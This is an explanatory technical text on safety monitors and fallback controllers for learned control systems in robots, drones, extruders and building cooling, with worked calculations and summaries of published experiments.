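*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers originally used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software during operation. The architecture suits learned models because the safety argument depends on the verified controller, the monitor and the switching rule. As with the extruder's temperature trip, most of this argument still holds after retraining, but engineers have to check that the retrained model can't act faster or more forcefully than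 the monitor allows for.

The switching rule has to depend on what the fallback can still do. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and its fallback brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 50 m to stop. If an obstacle is 60 m ahead, the fallback can prevent a collision, but at 45 m it can't. Nothing has visibly gone wrong at either distance, so a monitor that switches control only after visible trouble would act too late.

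### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can bring the machine back to normal without breaking a limit on the way. Its exact shape is usually unknown, so engineers look for a simpler shape that fits inside it. A common choice is an ellipsoid:

V(x) = x'Px ≤ c

Here x is a column of deviations from the normal state, x' is x written as a row, P is a matrix of weights and c sets the size of the ellipsoid. For a linear system that follows dx/dt = Ax under the fallback, engineers choose a positive definite matrix Q and solve A'P + PA = −Q for P. V then falls whenever the fallback is in control, so the machine's state cannot leave the ellipsoid.

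Suppose a robot arm is x₁ cm away from its planned path and moving away from it at x₂ cm/s. The fallback accelerates the arm by −2x₁ − 3x₂. With Q equal to four times the identity matrix, the equation gives

V = 5x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂²

A fixture stands 2 cm from the path. The largest distance within the ellipse is √c/2, so c can be at most 16.

| Distance from the path | Speed away from the path | V | Inside the ellipse? |
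|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | −2 cm/s (returning) | 5 | Yes |
| 1 cm | 2 cm/s | 13 | Yes |
| 1 cm | 3 cm/s | 20 | No |

The distance is the same in every row, so a monitor that measured only distance could not distinguish between the rows. The ellipse leaves out some states from which the fallback could recover, so the monitor switches earlier than necessary. In the last row, for example, solving the equations exactly shows that the fallback would stop the arm 1.56 cm from the path, short of the fixture.

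The test also needs a margin for delay and disturbance. Suppose 0.1 seconds pass between a measurement and the fallback's first command. During that time, the learned controller and outside forces may together accelerate the arm in the wrong direction at up to 10 cm/s². An arm measured at 1 cm and 2 cm/s could therefore reach 1.25 cm and 3 cm/s, where V is 24, well outside the ellipse.

To find a safe threshold, engineers can treat √V as a distance r from the normal state, with the edge of the ellipse at √16 = 4. In 0.1 seconds, the arm's existing speed can increase r by up to 13%, and the unwanted acceleration can add another 1.05. The monitor must switch while

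1.13·r + 1.05 ≤ 4

This gives r = 2.6, so the monitor should switch when V reaches about 6.7. The delay of a tenth of a second reduces the area available to the learned controller by more than half. The guarantee also requires a motor that can deliver an acceleration of about 12 cm/s², the most that the fallback commands inside the ellipse. Once the fallback has taken over, it keeps the arm inside the ellipse as long as outside forces accelerate the arm by less than 2.4 cm/s².

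### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built the architecture into two physical machines. In each, a single computer chip runs two software domains, kept apart by a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer among several operating systems. One domain runs the neural network under Linux, whose timing is hard to predict and which is more exposed to cyberattacks. The other runs the monitor and the verified controller. The network can send it proposals, but only this domain can command the motors.

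The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a rotating arm. The rod falls over unless a motor keeps moving the arm. A small network with 128 hidden neurons controlled the motor. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated x'Px from two angles and their rates of change, with P scaled so that x'Px equalled 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. It also checked whether the network's commands were arriving on time. When a strong push left the network heading towards instability, the monitor switched to the verified controller, which brought the pendulum back. The network resumed once x'Px had fallen below 0.1.

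The monitor tested only the present state. Nesti and colleagues point out that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. They omitted the prediction because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region, and the pendulum never escaped this way in their experiments. They also sampled states on the edge of the ellipsoid while varying the parameters of the pendulum's model by 5%, and found that the verified controller could recover from all of them.

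The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove a 20-metre course through a corridor about two metres wide. Its monitor used safety zones instead of an ellipsoid. A laser scanner measured the distance ahead and diagonally to both sides ten times a second. As an obstacle got closer, the verified controller limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover. After a stop, a person had to confirm before the network could drive again.

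The researchers drove the rover towards a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s, and the zones stopped it in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved and the zones slowed it in the curves, but it reached the end without a safety stop.

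These are example runs, so they don't provide a failure rate. The simulated attack used an input that the researchers had added for the purpose, so it tested the speed limits, not the computer's defences. The side zones are also weaker than the front ones, because larger zones would have caused many false stops in the narrow corridor. The paper justifies the smaller zones partly by noting that the network never commands more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit.

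### Regions, predictions and uncertainty

A monitor can base its decision on a region computed in advance, on predictions made during operation, or on the learned model's uncertainty.

| Basis | Work during operation | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed region | One short formula | Fast, and provable for the modelled machine | Often too small, so the monitor switches early |
| Prediction | Calculate every state the machine could reach in the next moments | Fits the current situation | May not finish in time |
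| Uncertainty threshold | Compare the model's uncertainty with a limit | Needs no region or prediction | Does not show whether the fallback can recover |

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains why predictions don't simply replace precomputed regions. Because disturbances are uncertain, the program has to predict a whole set of possible states. At every step, it encloses that set in a manageable shape that is always slightly too large. The excess accumulates until the predicted set touches obstacles that the machine would miss, so this method can also switch to the fallback too early. If the calculation takes longer than the control cycle, the monitor has no valid result when it needs one.

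Jäger and colleagues' method divides the operating conditions into small ranges and does the slow calculations in advance. The program then assembles the recoverable region for the current conditions while the machine runs. A robot following a path therefore no longer has to use a region on a gentle bend that is small enough for the sharpest one. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle. They tested the design in simulation and on a physical robot, and report that it remained safe when they injected faults.

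### Calibrating an uncertainty threshold

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) uses cases in which the learned controller did badly to derive the level of uncertainty that triggers the fallback. The study simulates electricity networks in which the controller sets generators, batteries and other equipment. Several neural networks estimate how well each proposed action will turn out, and the disagreement between their estimates is the uncertainty score. The fallback solves the electricity network's equations for one time step at a time and chooses the cheapest action within the limits.

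The calibration has four steps:

1. Compare the learned controller with a reference controller on states that were not in the training data, such as surges in demand or sudden losses of solar power.
2. Keep the critical states, in which the learned controller breaks network limits or loses reward by much more than the reference does.
3. Calculate the uncertainty score for each critical state.
4. Set the threshold so that only a chosen share of these scores, such as 10%, lies below it.

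With 200 critical states and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is roughly the 20th lowest score, and the other 180 states trigger the fallback.

At this tolerance, the fallback ran in 75.8% of the held-out test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from broken network limits in critical states. Raising the tolerance to 20% reduced these figures to 61.5% and 88.0%. The fallback ran in most test episodes at both settings, so this approach needs a fallback that the operator can accept using often.

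Zhang also compared the uncertainty score with four conventional detectors that measure how far the inputs lie from the training data. The detectors recognised unfamiliar episodes about as well, but only the uncertainty score showed which ones were harmful. Its rank correlation with the loss of reward was 0.61, where 1 means that both rank the episodes in the same order. The detectors' correlations were between −0.22 and −0.16.

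Scores from separately trained models are not comparable, so Zhang calibrates each model on its own. A plant that used this method would need a new threshold after every retraining. The tolerance applies only to conditions like those in the calibration data. Like any uncertainty check, the method can also miss a new lot of pellets.

### Planning so that a fallback stays available

Some fallbacks are safe only in certain places. A delivery drone can land when its camera system fails, but not in the middle of a busy road. No switching rule can solve this once the drone is there, so the normal controller has to keep a safe landing within reach. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, do this with a form of model predictive control. At every step, the controller:

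1. calculates a normal plan towards the goal and a fallback plan that doesn't use the camera system;
2. accepts the fallback plan only if it ends in a recovery set, where a simple rule keeps the drone safe without the camera, such as on the ground beside the road;
3. makes both plans start with the same command;
4. applies that command and plans again, or continues with the last fallback plan if the monitor raises an alarm.

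Because the command is shared, the drone has always completed the first step of a valid fallback plan. If the camera system then fails, the drone can go straight to the second step.

In a simulation, the drone had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe. It slowed down, stayed able to land on the near side, and crossed only after finding a plan that ended on the far side. With a controller that looked for a landing place only after the failure, the drone came down in the unsafe strip.

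The drone simulations used a perfect alarm. For a real one, Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold from recorded failures. If the calibration data contain n failures and the engineers choose a tolerance δ, the probability of missing a failure is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1)

With δ = 5% and 99 recorded failures, this is 6%. A guarantee of 1% in total needs more than 99 failures, which may be hard to collect on a real machine. The method can still need much less data than a new perception model. In a simulator of a taxiing aircraft, it needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than retraining would have. Engineers may therefore be able to adapt the monitor to new conditions well before a corrected model is ready.

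The bound holds only if operating conditions match those during calibration. The safety guarantee also assumes that the remaining sensors are accurate, disturbances stay within known limits and a valid fallback plan exists at the start.

### What the CALF wrapper guarantees

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) addresses whether a machine eventually reaches its goal. Its CALF wrapper is a program that chooses between a learned controller and a fallback at every step. It uses a critic, a network trained with the learned controller to estimate future reward. When the critic's estimate exceeds a stored benchmark by a set amount, the learned controller acts and the estimate becomes the new benchmark. Otherwise the fallback acts, except at random steps when the learned controller acts anyway. These exceptions become rarer over time.

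The guarantee holds because the benchmark can rise only a limited number of times. Suppose it starts at −100, the critic's estimate can never exceed 0, and each improvement must be at least 0.5. The benchmark can then rise at most 200 times. The random exceptions also stop eventually, and after that only the fallback acts. If the fallback is guaranteed to have at least a 99% probability of reaching the goal, for example, so is the combination.

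The fallback must reach the goal with the required probability from every starting state and then keep the machine there. The critic's estimates also need an upper limit, which engineers can impose by capping them. The wrapper needs no model of the machine. In four simulated tasks, its observed rate of reaching the goal was the highest possible.

But the wrapper does not prevent accidents on the way to the target. A robot arm could hit a fixture and still get there, so it would need separate protection against collisions. Since the learned controller acts only a limited number of times, the method is better suited to tasks that end, such as moving a part into position, than to continuous ones, such as running an extruder for months.

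### Late switches and rapid switching

A monitor can make the right decision too late. At 3 m/s, the rover travels 30 cm during one 100-millisecond cycle of its laser scanner, before any braking begins. Engineers have to plan for the longest delay, which may be much longer than the shortest. In the pendulum experiment, a round trip to the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, and the control cycle was 4 milliseconds long. Drift statistics are too slow for this kind of switch, but they can justify a planned change to the fallback.

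Using the same threshold to switch in both directions creates a different problem. Suppose the arm's monitor switches to the fallback when V rises above 6.7 and back as soon as V falls below 6.7. If the learned controller keeps pushing the arm outwards, control may change at almost every check. This rapid switching, called chattering, makes the motion jerky and wears out the motor.

Hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for leaving and returning, reduces chattering. For example, the learned controller may be allowed to resume only when V is below 0.67, a tenth of the exit threshold, which is the same ratio as in the pendulum experiment. The fallback then has to bring the arm much closer to the path before the learned controller can resume, which takes at most about three seconds without further disturbances. A lower return threshold means fewer switches but more time on the fallback.

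Hysteresis alone doesn't guarantee stability. Rapid switching between two stable controllers can make deviations grow, because each controller may briefly increase some deviations before reducing them. A minimum dwell time keeps a controller active until the overall deviation has fallen. In a Simplex system, this minimum should apply only to the fallback, because the monitor must be able to remove the learned controller at any moment.

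### Jumps in the command

Even a well-timed switch can disturb the machine if the two controllers output different commands. Suppose a learned model runs an extruder's screw at 60 revolutions per minute (rpm) while a PID controller is on standby. The PID controller's integral part is 50 rpm and its proportional part adds 2 rpm, so at the switch the command immediately drops from 60 to 52 rpm, and the melt pressure drops with it. The difference can grow during a long standby, because the integral keeps accumulating an error that the inactive controller cannot correct.

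Bumpless transfer avoids the jump by starting the fallback from the current actuator value. At the moment of the switch, and ignoring the derivative part, the software sets

integral part = current command − proportional part = 60 − 2 = 58 rpm

The PID controller's first command is then also 60 rpm, and the command changes gradually from there. This is the right choice when the learned model has become inaccurate but its last command was harmless. If the model's last command was a dangerous 120 rpm, starting from that value would prolong the danger. The software should first limit the command to a safe range, and an emergency stop should not wait for a smooth transition.

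Another way to avoid a jump is to blend the two commands, gradually increasing the fallback's share. Jäger and colleagues warn that such mixtures are hard to prove safe, because the commands can cancel each other out. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture sends the vehicle straight at it.

### Faults shared by the monitor and the model

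Separate software does not help if the monitor and the model depend on the same faulty measurement. The rover's laser scanner supplies distances to both the neural network and the monitor. If the scanner failed to detect a glass door, the network would drive the rover towards the door, the monitor would not stop it, and the rover would crash even though both software domains were working correctly.

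The remedy is a separate sensor, preferably of a different type. A bumper switch would detect the glass door on contact, and an ultrasonic sensor could detect it earlier. The hard-wired temperature trip on an extruder uses its own thermocouple for the same reason. Engineers also have to look for other shared parts, such as the power supply or the chip that hosts both domains.

### Safe switching with unknown dynamics

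A minimum dwell time normally requires a model of the machine. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, study how to set it while the controller is still learning how the machine behaves. Their system has to pass through a sequence of operating modes, such as different products on one line, and learns which mode comes next only after each switch. When the dynamics are known, it is enough to stay in a mode for at least

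ln(ρ·χ/α) / (−ln(1 − η)) control steps

Here η is the minimum share of V that the current controller removes per step, and ρ and χ describe how elongated the ellipsoids of the current and next controllers are. Apart from noise, the squared deviation at the next switch should then be at most α times its earlier value. With ρ = χ = 4, η = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the minimum is 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds with a control cycle of 0.1 seconds.

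If the dynamics are unknown, the algorithm estimates them from operating data. In each mode, it uses a known stabilizing fallback until it has enough data to certify a learned controller. Chekan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the deviations stay bounded and the fallback is needed in only a small and slowly growing number of periods. The main part of the performance loss, compared with a controller that knew the dynamics from the start, grows with the number of switches to the power of 3/4. With 16 times as many switches, this part is 8 times as large, or half as large per switch. Switches to modes that are harder to control add a further loss.

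The proof requires linear dynamics, known cost formulas, a stabilizing controller for every mode and an initial estimate close to the truth. It also assumes that the dynamics within each mode never change. A new lot of pellets would break that assumption and invalidate the learned controller's certification.

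## What long use of the fallback costs

A switching rule protects the machine for the next few seconds. If the corrected model takes two months to arrive, the plant runs on the fallback for about 1,440 hours and accumulates losses that would not matter in an emergency stop.

### Four measures

Four quantities cover most of these losses:

- Safety is how often the machine breaks a limit and how close it comes to one. An extruder at 240 bar is 60 bar away from a limit of 300 bar.
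- Energy per unit of output is the energy used divided by the good product, for example in kWh per kilogram. Scrap adds to the energy but not to the product.
- Throughput is the amount of good product per hour.
- Smoothness is how little the commands to the actuators change from one moment to the next. For moving machines, engineers also use jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. If an arm's acceleration rises from 0 to 2 m/s² in 0.1 seconds, the average jerk is 20 m/s³. Over 0.4 seconds, it is only 5 m/s³.

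Improving one measure can make another worse. Running an extruder more slowly lowers the pressure but uses more energy per kilogram, because the barrel loses about as much heat as before. If the barrel loses 10 kW and melting takes 0.2 kWh per kilogram, the line uses 0.3 kWh per kilogram at 100 kg an hour and 0.4 at 50. Limiting how fast the screw speed can change makes operation smoother but less safe when the machine has to react quickly. At a limit of 1 rpm per second, the screw needs 30 seconds to slow from 60 to 30 rpm, while the melt pressure can rise within seconds.

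Reducing unnecessary fluctuation improves all four measures together. A steadier screw speed keeps the pressure steadier and further from its limit, and it reduces scrap, which lowers the energy used per good kilogram. Retuning a badly tuned PID fallback can achieve this.

Energy use alone is a misleading measure of a controller's performance because a controller can save energy by not doing its job. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the valves that supply chilled water to a hotel's cooling units. The controller gets no reward for using less energy than its target, because otherwise its best strategy would be to keep the valve closed while the rooms got hot.

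### The share of time on the fallback

Let D be the time from detecting drift to the return of a corrected model, and M the time that the model then works. The fallback runs for

D / (M + D)

of the time. Suppose M is 87 days and the fallback uses 10% more energy than the model for the same output.

| D | Share of time on the fallback | Extra energy overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 days, as estimated earlier for Liveline | 2.4% | 0.24% |
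| 60 days | 41% | 4.1% |

An M of 87 days and a D of 2.1 days mean about four retrainings a year. Liveline retrains about three times as often, which raises the share to the 7% calculated earlier. A model that drifts quickly therefore needs a good fallback even if retraining is fast. The formula also counts time with undetected drift as part of M, although the model is already making worse product during that time.

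Whether a better fallback is worth its price depends mainly on this share. Suppose an extrusion line uses €50,000 of energy a year, and a €5,000 improvement would halve the fallback's extra consumption. With a D of 2.1 days, the improvement would save about €60 a year and take 85 years to pay for itself. With a D of 60 days, it would save about €1,000 a year and pay for itself in five years.

Lost output usually matters more. If the same line makes 2,400 kg a day and earns €0.50 per kilogram, a fallback that loses 8% of the output costs €96 a day. That is about €800 a year with the short delay and €14,000 with the long one. Improving the fallback therefore pays when retraining is slow or frequent, or when the fallback loses output the plant could have sold.

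The alternative is to shorten the delay. When the delay D is 60 days, halving it reduces the extra energy from 4.1% to 2.6%, while halving the fallback's extra consumption reduces the extra energy to 2.0%. Halving the delay helps less because retraining then happens more often. For very short delays, the two changes have almost the same effect.

### A safety controller in simulated caves

Several of these measures changed together in a simulation of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* (Ward, Paral and colleagues, 2025) compared a learned controller with a safety controller on flights between two points.

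The learned controller repeatedly draws 1,024 command sequences from a learned distribution, simulates each for 1.25 seconds and averages them, giving more weight to those with better results. The safety controller finds the shortest route, surrounds it with a chain of obstacle-free spheres and calculates a complete path inside them that limits control effort. A combined version flies with the learned controller until a runtime monitor classifies the surroundings as too different from those in training, then switches to the safety controller.

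The researchers trained and tuned the controllers in a space with one large block and tested them there and among pillars. They did the same with mine tunnels and a large chamber, both based on scans of real underground sites. Each entry below gives the success rate over 100 flights, the average time and the average control effort.

| Surroundings | Safety controller | Learned controller | Combined |
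|---|---|---|---|
| Block (familiar) | 100%, 40 s, 2.6 N | 100%, 36 s, 4.8 N | 99%, 39 s, 4.8 N |
| Pillars (unfamiliar) | 94%, 60 s, 3.3 N | 71%, 28 s, 5.0 N | 92%, 51 s, 4.0 N |
| Tunnels (familiar) | 93%, 145 s, 2.1 N | 88%, 43 s, 5.1 N | 92%, 46 s, 5.0 N |
| Chamber (unfamiliar) | 86%, 133 s, 2.6 N | 76%, 38 s, 4.9 N | 84%, 51 s, 4.2 N |

In unfamiliar surroundings, the safety controller's success rate fell by 6 and 7 percentage points, while the learned controller's fell by 29 and 12. The safety controller was slower everywhere, taking more than three times as long in the tunnels and the chamber. The combined version came within 2 points of the safety controller's success rate, a difference too small to be meaningful over 100 flights, and was much faster in the larger caves.

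Lower control effort doesn't necessarily mean lower energy use. Multiplying average effort by flight time gives a rough total, which is 40–90% higher for the safety controller in three of the four environments and about 40% lower in the one with the block. This total doesn't measure energy use, which Ward and colleagues don't report. They call the safety controller smoother but give no figures for jerk or changes in the commands.

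The learned controller's flight times include only successful flights, which makes them look better than they should. Even so, it would be the better choice among the pillars if only throughput mattered. If failed flights take as long as successful ones, it would complete 91 flights an hour and fail 37 times, while the safety controller would complete 56 and fail fewer than four times.

A robust fallback can also be less precise. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration*, trained a general controller for a simulated humanoid robot and a robust version that practised with stronger pushes and heavier loads. When the robot walked using only the robust version, its tracking error was 0.568, where 1 is the tolerance, and it stayed up in 97.7% of trials. Switching between the two controllers reduced the error slightly, to 0.542, but the robot stayed up in 96.8% of trials.

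Smoothness depended more on the switching rule. The rule Ye and colleagues propose switches controllers to improve performance only after another controller's predicted advantage has accumulated past a threshold. Without this threshold, the number of switches in a 20-second trial rose from 1.85 to 31.34, or about one every 0.6 seconds, while tracking error barely changed.

### What better control is worth at Liveline

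Liveline's PID fallback performs well on product quality. Gu and colleagues report an average process capability (Cpk) of 2.63 without control, 3.05 with tuned PID control and 3.37 to 3.81 with learned control, or 10–25% above PID. Constraint violations fell from 7% without control to zero under both controllers.

Customers commonly require a Cpk of 1.33, or 1.67 for critical dimensions. At a Cpk of 3.05, the nearer tolerance limit is more than nine standard deviations from the mean, so if measurements are normally distributed, practically no part would fall outside it. Raising the Cpk to 3.81 would then prevent almost no additional scrap.

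The gain is worth something if the plant uses the smaller spread to save material. Take a pipe wall with limits of 2.7 and 3.3 mm, a mean of 3.0 mm and a required Cpk of 1.67. The plant can move the mean down until the lower limit is 5.01 standard deviations away:

| Control | Cpk with the mean at 3.0 mm | Standard deviation | Lowest permitted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 3.05 | 0.033 mm | 2.864 mm |
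| Learned, lower figure | 3.37 | 0.030 mm | 2.849 mm |
| Learned, higher figure | 3.81 | 0.026 mm | 2.832 mm |

Thinning the wall under PID control saves about 4.5% of the plastic. The learned controller saves another 0.5–1.1%, which could be substantial for a plant that processes thousands of tonnes a year. If the plant keeps the mean wall thickness at 3.0 mm, switching to PID for two months barely affects quality.

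However, the average Cpk can be high even when one dimension has a poor result. If nine dimensions had a Cpk of 3.25 and the tenth had 1.25, the average would still be 3.05, but the tenth would miss the customer's requirement. Gu and colleagues found the largest gains on outputs that varied most without control, so the learned controller may help such a dimension more than the averages suggest.

The comparison is also partly simulated, because it covers all three kinds of control on the same production runs and only one controller can have run the machine each time. The uncontrolled result comes from the company's own process model. The study gives no figures for energy, throughput or smoothness, so it can't show all the drawbacks of using PID.

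### Energy trials in buildings

Building cooling allows a more direct comparison, because the learned and conventional controllers can run the same equipment on alternate days. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this for three months at each of two chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning. The learned controller set temperatures and flows and chose which equipment to run. The conventional controller used rules written by engineers, and the building's software could switch back to it.

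To make the comparison fair, the researchers discarded the first two hours after each change of controller and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at a university campus and 13% less at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

These savings have to be converted to give the cost of the fallback. If the model uses 91% as much energy as the rules, returning to the rules increases consumption by

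1 / 0.91 − 1 = 9.9%

For the second site, the increase is 14.9%. The 10% assumed in the time-share example is therefore realistic for a chiller plant.

The energy wasted by running on the fallback also depends on the season. The learned controller saved more in cool weather and at low demand. Luo and colleagues suggest that on hot days the equipment runs close to its maximum, which leaves the controller fewer choices. A month on the fallback in October could therefore waste a larger share of energy than one in July. The rules had also been tuned before the trial, so the learned controller might save more when compared with an average plant's rules.

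Falling back to a better conventional controller can avoid much of the extra energy use. In Mulayim's (2025) *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, a residential heat pump used 20.9% less energy with a learned controller than with constant temperature settings, and 18.1% less with model predictive control. Switching from the learned controller to constant settings would therefore increase consumption by 26%, compared with 3.5% for switching to model predictive control. Both savings are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 2.6–38.3% and 4.4–30.9%, so the trial does not show which of the two controllers uses less energy. Model predictive control also takes more engineering work. Mulayim estimates that the learned controller would need about a third less in another house.

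Other trials found savings of similar size but used different comparisons. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a saving of about 10% over two months in an office, compared with static settings. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) found cooling savings of roughly 7–27%, but 18 of the 28 control studies it reviewed used only simulation or recorded data, and just three reported results from a facility in production.

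Even a physical trial can exaggerate the saving if it covers only part of a building. Suppose a new controller saves 2 kWh by heating a conference room less, but the rooms next to it lose more heat through the walls and need another 1.5 kWh. The building saves only 0.5 kWh. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) found 46 papers, 57% of those it examined, in which the researchers controlled only part of a building. None of them explicitly accounted for this heat transfer.

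Small differences also take a long time to measure. For their hotel project, Ali and colleagues calculate that about four weeks of data would be enough to measure a 10% saving to within half its size at 68% confidence. A 5% saving would take about four months. A plant that spends 2.1 days on the fallback every three months would need more than three years to collect four weeks of fallback data. It can get an answer sooner by alternating between the model and the fallback while the model still works well.

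Ali and colleagues have not yet measured any energy savings themselves, because their learned controller has only proposed valve positions without applying them. Its proposals jumped between extremes on one type of cooling unit it was not trained on. A conventional valve controller could be smoother on that type of unit, even if it used more energy.

### Slower robots and cars

A common way to keep a robot working while its learned model is unavailable is to slow it down. Following the same path in twice the time halves the speed and cuts the acceleration to a quarter and the jerk to an eighth. The robot is then easier to stop and moves more smoothly, but it makes fewer parts.

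The loss of output depends on how much of the robot's cycle is movement and on how fast the next machine runs. If a robot moves for 8 seconds per part and spends another 4 seconds gripping and waiting, it handles 300 parts an hour. At half speed, the cycle takes 16 + 4 = 20 seconds and output falls to 180 parts an hour, a loss of 40%. If the next machine needs 15 seconds per part, the line's output falls from 240 parts an hour to 180, a loss of 25%. If that machine needs 20 seconds, slowing the robot doesn't reduce the line's output.

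A separate safety scanner can reduce the loss further by slowing the robot only when somebody is near. If people are nearby 10% of the time, average output is

0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 180 = 288 parts an hour

and the loss is 4% instead of 40%. This works only if the scanner does not depend on the unavailable model and if the fault is harmless at full speed when nobody is near. An arm that drops heavy parts or hits the machine next to it would still have to run slowly.

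Restricting where a robotaxi may drive has a similar effect. Suppose a trip takes 15 minutes by freeway or 30 minutes on other roads, plus 5 minutes to pick up the passenger. Without freeways, a car makes 1.7 such trips an hour instead of 3, so the fleet needs 75% more cars to make the same number of these trips. Trips that never used a freeway are unaffected.

### Choosing a fallback for long use

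A fallback for long use should meet every safety limit and, within those limits, keep the other losses low. Engineers can write this as a constrained problem:

minimise a·(extra energy) + b·(lost output) + c·(command changes)

subject to every safety limit

The weights a, b and c convert the losses into a common unit, such as euros per day. Safety has no weight because unsafe candidates are excluded.

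Suppose an extrusion line will need a fallback for two months. An independent shutdown protects it against excess pressure, and the fallback may trigger that shutdown at most once per 10,000 hours. The candidates, with invented figures, are:

| Fallback | Shutdowns per 10,000 hours | Extra energy per kg | Lost output | Average change in screw speed per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe at full speed | 3 | 3% | 0% | 1 rpm |
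| PID with an updated recipe | 0.5 | 10% | 8% | 1 rpm |
| The same at half speed | 0.1 | 25% | 50% | 1 rpm |
| Model predictive control | 0.8 | 4% | 3% | 5 rpm |

The engineers discard the old recipe because it breaks the safety limit. They also discard half speed, because it is worse than PID at the higher speed on two of the three losses and no better on the third. Engineers call such an option dominated, and no choice of positive weights could make it the best.

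The choice between the remaining two depends on the weights. Suppose each 1% of extra energy costs €1.50 a day and each rpm of average change costs €10 a day in wear and scrap. Suppose also that each 1% of lost output costs €12 a day if the plant can sell everything it makes, but nothing if the line has spare hours to catch up.

| Fallback | Daily cost if the plant sells everything | Daily cost with spare hours |
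|---|---|---|
| PID with an updated recipe | €121 | €25 |
| Model predictive control | €92 | €56 |

Model predictive control is the better choice for a busy plant and PID for one with spare hours, so the choice may need to change when orders pick up.

Half speed produces the fewest shutdowns, but the calculation includes no benefit for being safer than the limit requires. If the engineers doubt their estimates, they should tighten the limit. With a limit of 0.3 shutdowns per 10,000 hours, only half speed would still qualify.

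The learned controller in the chiller trials already works in this order. According to Luo and colleagues, it samples 100,000 combinations of settings that respect fixed limits and predicts the energy use and other measurements for each. After adding a margin for uncertainty, it discards combinations predicted to break a limit and normally chooses a remaining one with low predicted energy use. A conventional fallback could use the same procedure with physical equations instead of neural networks.

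Such limits are hard to write down. The chiller plants had 59 limits on the settings and 24 on later measurements, such as temperatures. Some combinations of limits left no permitted setting, so the engineers had to work out with the building managers which limits were necessary. A fallback needs a defined response, such as a controlled stop, for when no setting is permitted. A separate shutdown is still necessary because a limit on a future temperature holds only if the prediction is right.

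### Why safety does not belong in the weighted sum

Pricing each shutdown at €10,000 and adding it to the other costs would make the unsafe old recipe cheaper than model predictive control at the busy plant. The old recipe would cost €86.50 a day, including €72 for shutdowns, while model predictive control would cost €111.

The price would have to exceed about €15,000 to reverse this choice, or about €21,000 if the profit per kilogram doubled. Higher profits would therefore justify exposing the people near the extruder to more of the hazard, even though the hazard itself has not changed. With a fixed limit, higher profits can affect only the choice among fallbacks that are safe enough.

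A weighted sum can also reduce one kind of violation while increasing another, even though better voltage does not make an overloaded cable safe. In one of Zhang's simulated electricity networks, weighting voltage violations twice as heavily as overloads, rather than equally, halved the average voltage violation but raised the average overload from 5.6 to 9.1 percentage points. The results varied widely between runs, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

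Capping a penalty also creates a problem, because reducing an error does not improve the score while the error stays above the cap. In the hotel controller's scoring, the discomfort penalty reaches its maximum of 0.4 points when the temperature is 2 °C from its target. A room 5 °C too warm therefore gets the same comfort penalty as one 2 °C too warm. In one simulated training run, Ali and colleagues found that the controller spent 11–51% of its steps more than 2 °C from the target.

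Weights are still useful for preferences that people are willing to trade, such as using slightly more energy to reduce valve movement. They can also help people decide how strict a safety limit should be, since no machine has zero risk. But people should make that decision openly and in advance, not leave it to a controller that recalculates the limit whenever prices change.

### Costs that grow with time

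Some safety risks are negligible over an hour but significant over two months, most simply because the fallback has more time in which to fail. At 0.5 shutdowns per 10,000 hours, the PID fallback is expected to cause 0.0025 shutdowns in 2.1 days and 0.072 in 60 days. Long use also invalidates any safety analysis that assumed the fallback would run for only a few hours a year. The plant has less protection while the fallback is running, because no other controller is ready to take over from it.

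Wear depends on how the fallback uses the equipment. A valve that moves every five minutes makes 17,280 movements in 60 days, while one that moves every 15 minutes makes 5,760. Fixed rules may also run one machine much more than another. If they always start the same one of a plant's two chillers first, that chiller could run for 1,440 hours in 60 days while the other stands idle. Luo and colleagues report that their plants had to balance running times over several weeks. Dirt and mineral deposits also reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, so rules that suited a clean chiller may gradually become inefficient.

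The fallback may also lack useful functions of the learned model. The chiller controller learned to compensate for some poorly calibrated sensors, and simple rules would use the raw readings again. The fallback in Zhang's electricity network optimizes a single time step, so its calculation includes no benefit from charging a battery at night for use the next day. One of the simulated networks has ten batteries of 2 MWh each, and daytime electricity costs about 56% more than at night. At a night price of €100 per MWh, failing to use the full 20 MWh would forgo savings of up to about €1,100 a day, before battery losses.

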